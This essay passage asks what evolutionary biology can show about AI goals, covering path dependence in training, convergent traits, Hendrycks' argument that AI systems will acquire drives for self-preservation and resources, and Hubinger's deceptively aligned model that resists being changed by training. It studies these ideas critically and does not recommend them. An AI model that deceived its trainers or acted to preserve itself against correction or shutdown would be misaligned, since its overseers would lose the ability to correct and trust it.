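### Would agreement between runs mean that nobody could change the result?

Even if nearly every training run produced a deceptive model, developers might still be able to change the outcome, because runs that agree by default can still respond to deliberate intervention. In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (2022), Hebbar and Hubinger list variation between seeds and sensitivity to early interventions as separate properties.

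A commenter on their post supposes that all but one in 10^15 random starting points lead to the same result. Developers who changed only the random seed would then almost never see a different result. But choosing one possibility out of 10^15 takes only about 50 bits of information, or 50 yes-or-no choices, and the commenter argues that a simple change to training could easily have that much effect.

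The commenter illustrated this with a small network that learned to separate two classes of points. A network trained with a penalty on the size of its weights for only the first 100 or so steps learned a different boundary from one trained without the penalty, and the difference lasted for at least 5,000 more steps. This shows that a brief intervention can have a lasting effect, but not that nearly all seeds would otherwise have given similar results. A boundary between points is also very different from a goal.

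Another commenter accepted the reasoning but would not call the result path dependence, because the path makes no difference across ordinary runs. The two seem to disagree mainly about words. Variation between seeds mostly reflects unpredictability, since the runs are treated alike, whereas the effect of an intervention shows causal dependence, since the runs then have different pasts. Training that reaches the same outcome in every ordinary run can still reach a different one after an intervention.

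The biological parallels in this table are approximate.

| Do runs treated alike agree? | Does an early intervention last? | Biological parallel | What it would mean for developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | *E. coli* without *fimA* in tubes | One early change could redirect every run |
| Yes | No | Fruit flies moved to a new breeding schedule | Only pressures that continue to the end would matter |
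| No | Yes | Proteins evolved from different ancestors | Steering would help, but each run would need checking |
| No | No | No clear case among these experiments | Early steering would fail, and one run would say little about the next |

Convergence in nature can support only the claim that outcomes are similar by default, because nobody was trying to prevent eyes or spindle-shaped bodies from evolving. It can't show that developers who tried to prevent a trait would fail.

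Commenters expected path dependence to vary between training methods, so developers may also be able to influence it. According to Hebbar and Hubinger, high path dependence would make checks during training more informative and early corrections more durable. But it would make it harder for one laboratory to rely on another's results.

### Do any convergent traits concern motives?

Most of the convergent traits that biologists discuss are physical features, chemical processes or abilities. Even if AI systems all converged on the same abilities and concepts, their goals could still differ. Hubinger describes three kinds of model that all understand what the developers want, but the deceptive kind does not care about it for its own sake.

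Writers have drawn opposite conclusions from evolution about the goals AI systems will acquire. According to *The Selfish Machine*, Dan Hendrycks argues that AI systems will evolve by natural selection and so acquire drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* calls cooperation "a convergent attractor" and expects superintelligent systems descended from language models to carry human values. But parasitism and cooperation have both evolved many times, so the fact that a trait evolved repeatedly cannot settle which goals AI systems will acquire. That depends on which pressures act on them.

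*The Selfish Machine* replies to Hendrycks that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more intelligent agents direct it, so AI systems need not acquire the drives typical of evolved animals. Selective breeding supports this reply, since people have bred both gentle dogs and aggressive ones. The reply is weaker where competition between companies or armed forces leaves developers little choice about what to select for. But this objection about competition concerns which models people keep and copy, not whether separate training runs produce the same goals.

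Self-preservation in animals is not evidence for instrumental convergence, the claim that a system with almost any long-term goal can work out that being shut down would prevent it from achieving that goal. An animal can flee a predator without any such reasoning. Selection acted on survival directly, because dead animals leave no more offspring. Where dying serves reproduction, animals evolve to die. Worker honeybees die after stinging a mammal to defend the hive, and Pacific salmon die after spawning. Nearly all animals avoid harm, but many of them inherited their basic responses to danger from common ancestors, so they are not independent cases of convergence.

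There is better evidence that parental care evolved independently in different lineages. Birds, mammals and some fish, frogs and insects guard or feed their young, and the insects' brains are very different from those of the vertebrates. But parental care evolved because the young carry their parents' genes, and ordinary AI training has no equivalent selection pressure. A motive can therefore be convergent among animals and still provide little evidence about AI goals.

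*Biomimetic alignment* (2023), one of the few proposals to use biology as evidence about motives, suggests learning from how natural selection has aligned animals' brains with their genes over 540 million years. This alignment often depends on cues that fail in unfamiliar situations. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards street lights instead of the sea, small birds feed cuckoo chicks in their nests, and some male beetles in Australia have tried to mate with beer bottles. These cues have little in common, and beetles are only distantly related to turtles and birds, so a shared mechanism is unlikely to explain all the cases.

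Such cases are probably the best evidence that evolution offers about goals. They suggest that selecting for an outcome often produces motives tied to something that usually accompanies it. This supports the starting point of Hubinger's argument, which is a model with rough substitutes for the intended goal. It also resembles the case of the agent that learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. The evidence carries over only in part, because training may correct a mistaken goal more precisely than evolution does, at least on familiar inputs, given the difference between genomes and weights that Pope stresses.

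The same cases do not support the later steps towards deception. A bird feeding a cuckoo is mistaken, but it is not pretending to want something else. Spiders that mimic ants deceive other animals, not natural selection. A deceptively aligned model would have to understand how training changes it and act to prevent that change, whereas humans are, as far as anyone knows, the only animals that have understood natural selection.

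Humans are therefore the only close comparison. Asked whether people are deceptively aligned with their own brains' reward systems, Hubinger said they partly are. People take antidepressants, for example, and might one day redesign reward systems they dislike. He also warned that reality is messier than his three categories.

Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, notes that nature has produced human-like intelligence only once, so any conclusion rests on a sample of one. Billions of people don't enlarge that sample, because they all inherited the same kind of brain. Humans show that a search process can produce minds that resist the selection that shaped them, but not how often it would. Repeated training runs could provide the independent cases that biology lacks. Researchers could train agents from many random seeds on tasks like the coin task, then move the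 coin and record what each agent pursues.
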